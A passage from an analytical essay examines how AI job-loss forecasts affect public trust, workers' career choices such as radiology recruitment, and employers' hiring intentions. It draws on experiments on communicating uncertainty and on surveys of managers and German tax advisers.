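None of these studies measured whether people trust economists, banks or newspapers less after a job forecast fails. If Menon and Zhang's participants did find the 2060 date more believable, people may doubt forecasts that sound exaggerated. But the researchers acknowledge they didn't test the credibility of expert forecasts.

Some polls about trust and AI don't measure trust in forecasts. Quinnipiac found that 21 percent of Americans trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, but this result concerns the answers AI tools give. The share who believe that the people leading AI development do not represent their interests rose from 37 to 47 percent in a year. This result is more relevant because some AI leaders are also well-known forecasters, but the question didn't mention forecasts.

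In a proper test, researchers would show people a forecast and its outcome, then ask whether they would believe the same forecaster again and whom they blame for any apparent error. When ITIF announced that the job losses "predicted" in 2013 hadn't happened, a reader could reasonably have lost trust in Frey and Osborne for a prediction they never made. In that case, the distortion would have damaged trust in an accurate forecaster.

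Researchers have better evidence on whether experts lose trust by admitting uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. The researchers expressed uncertainty in words or as numerical ranges in short news texts, some on contested subjects such as immigration and climate change. Numerical ranges had only a minor effect on trust. People's existing beliefs influenced how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

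Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested whether giving a range instead of a single figure affects trust, using COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Those who saw a range found the number slightly less trustworthy, but they trusted its source just as much.

Older studies of environmental health risks had more mixed results. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 percent of participants across several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of the opposite. In one study, about a third thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent.

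On this evidence, a bank or consultancy has little reason to fear that publishing its range will hurt its credibility. But Kerr and colleagues gave ranges for current statistics in these experiments, whereas McKinsey's estimate of job displacement by 2030 ran from 10 million to 800 million. Readers who accept a modest margin of error might decide that a range this wide is useless.

The experiments also measured trust immediately after reading, and the main benefit of a range may come years later. Goldman's baseline is that 6 to 7 percent of workers will be displaced, with a range of 3 to 14 percent. If the actual share turns out to be 4 percent, someone who read only the baseline will think the bank was wrong, but someone who also read the range will not. People may not remember a range for that long, however.

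### Careers

News reports describe people who have left office careers because they expect AI to damage those careers. SmarterArticles' blog post *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) summarises a Guardian report of 6 November 2026 on several such Americans. A software engineer joined the police, and Vanessa Hsia left public relations after nearly a decade to study comparative literature. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports similar moves into teaching, health care and the trades.

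The Guardian presented these as individual stories, not as evidence of an exodus, and even individually they don't clearly show the effect of a forecast. The engineer said AI had taken much of the thinking and fun out of coding. Hsia described burnout and said software was already doing some of the routine work. Jim O'Quinn, a Canadian graphic designer who became a personal trainer, talked about what he had "seen so far". These people were reacting at least partly to their own experience, and might have left without reading a forecast of job losses.

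Surveys cover more people but often measure what they would consider doing rather than what they have decided. SmarterArticles cites a poll by the job site FlexJobs in which more than 60 percent of over 3,000 white-collar professionals said they would consider switching to a skilled trade for more stability. Considering a switch doesn't commit anyone to it, and the figure doesn't show how many have switched or would have considered it anyway.

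Radiology seems to offer a better test, though not a conclusive one. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about the profession was famous, and employment kept growing. If the mistaken forecast frightened students away, it would have reduced the supply of doctors hospitals still needed. *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* links the promotion of AI to radiology's fall in France from the most attractive specialty in 2012 to seventh place in 2017. Hinton's remark can explain at most the end of that decline, because four of the five years passed before or during 2016. Pay, working hours and the appeal of other specialties could also have changed the ranking.

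Surveys have found that some medical students worry about AI. *Changes in Radiology Due to Artificial Intelligence That Can Attract Medical Students* cites a 2022 study in which half of the students who ranked radiology among their top three choices were concerned about AI's impact on the field. Their concern had not stopped them from considering radiology, but this group excludes any students who had ruled it out because of AI. In a survey of Palestinian students, *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, 32 percent agreed that AI would replace radiologists within their lifetime, but 60 percent agreed that it would make radiologists more capable and efficient. Neither result comes from comparing students who had heard a prediction like Hinton's with similar students who had not, so the size of such a prediction's effect on recruitment is unknown.

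Experiments with workers do make that kind of comparison, and *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) summarises two. Lergetporer and colleagues found that workers underestimated how automatable their occupations were and changed their training plans when they learned the estimate. Golin and Rauh found that similar information had little effect on plans to retrain but increased support for redistribution. Both experiments measured intentions, and planning to take a course is a much smaller step than leaving a career.

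### Hiring

Employers' reactions matter more for the labour market, because an employer who expects AI to replace workers might stop hiring before it does. Two experiments tested this and got different results.

In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and United Kingdom one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI could displace workers, another covered its benefits for productivity, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies. Managers who saw the displacement video were less inclined to adopt AI or argue for it than the control group, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three scored below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. Their intentions to hire and keep staff were also lower, by 0.2 standard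 deviations, with 58 percent below the control average. The productivity video had no significant effect on average.

Brüll and colleagues surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. Advisers first estimated what share of the work machines could do in four tax occupations. Some then saw the estimates of the German Federal Employment Agency's research institute, which range from 57 percent of core tasks for auditors to 100 percent for tax clerks. Most had guessed too low, and they raised their estimates. Yet they did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people. Brüll and colleagues also linked the answers to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no change in actual vacancies.

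| | Merritt and colleagues | Brüll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What employers learned | AI could displace workers | How much of the work in their own field machines could do |
| Plans to adopt AI | Fell | Rose |
| Hiring plans | Fell moderately | No change |
| Job advertisements | Not measured | No change |

The two groups saw different information, which may explain some of the difference. The Germans saw estimates of how much of particular occupations could be automated, and afterwards expected higher revenue and profits, more staff training and new kinds of tasks. They seem to have read even an estimate of "100 percent" as a chance to serve more clients. The managers' video was about displacement, although part of its evidence came from exposure studies, including *GPTs are GPTs* and Goldman's 2023 report. Some managers may therefore have cut their hiring plans in response to figures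 that don't measure job losses.

The employers differed too. German tax advisers are short of clerks and charge fees set largely by a national schedule, so they gain by handling more work with the staff they have. Many of the managers supervise staff in companies they don't own and may see AI as a threat to their teams.

If managers acted on such intentions, an exaggerated forecast could cause some of the job losses it describes, even if the use of AI did not increase. But Merritt and colleagues measured intentions only minutes after the video, and the German vacancy data show no sign that employers cut hiring when they learn how much of the work could be automated.
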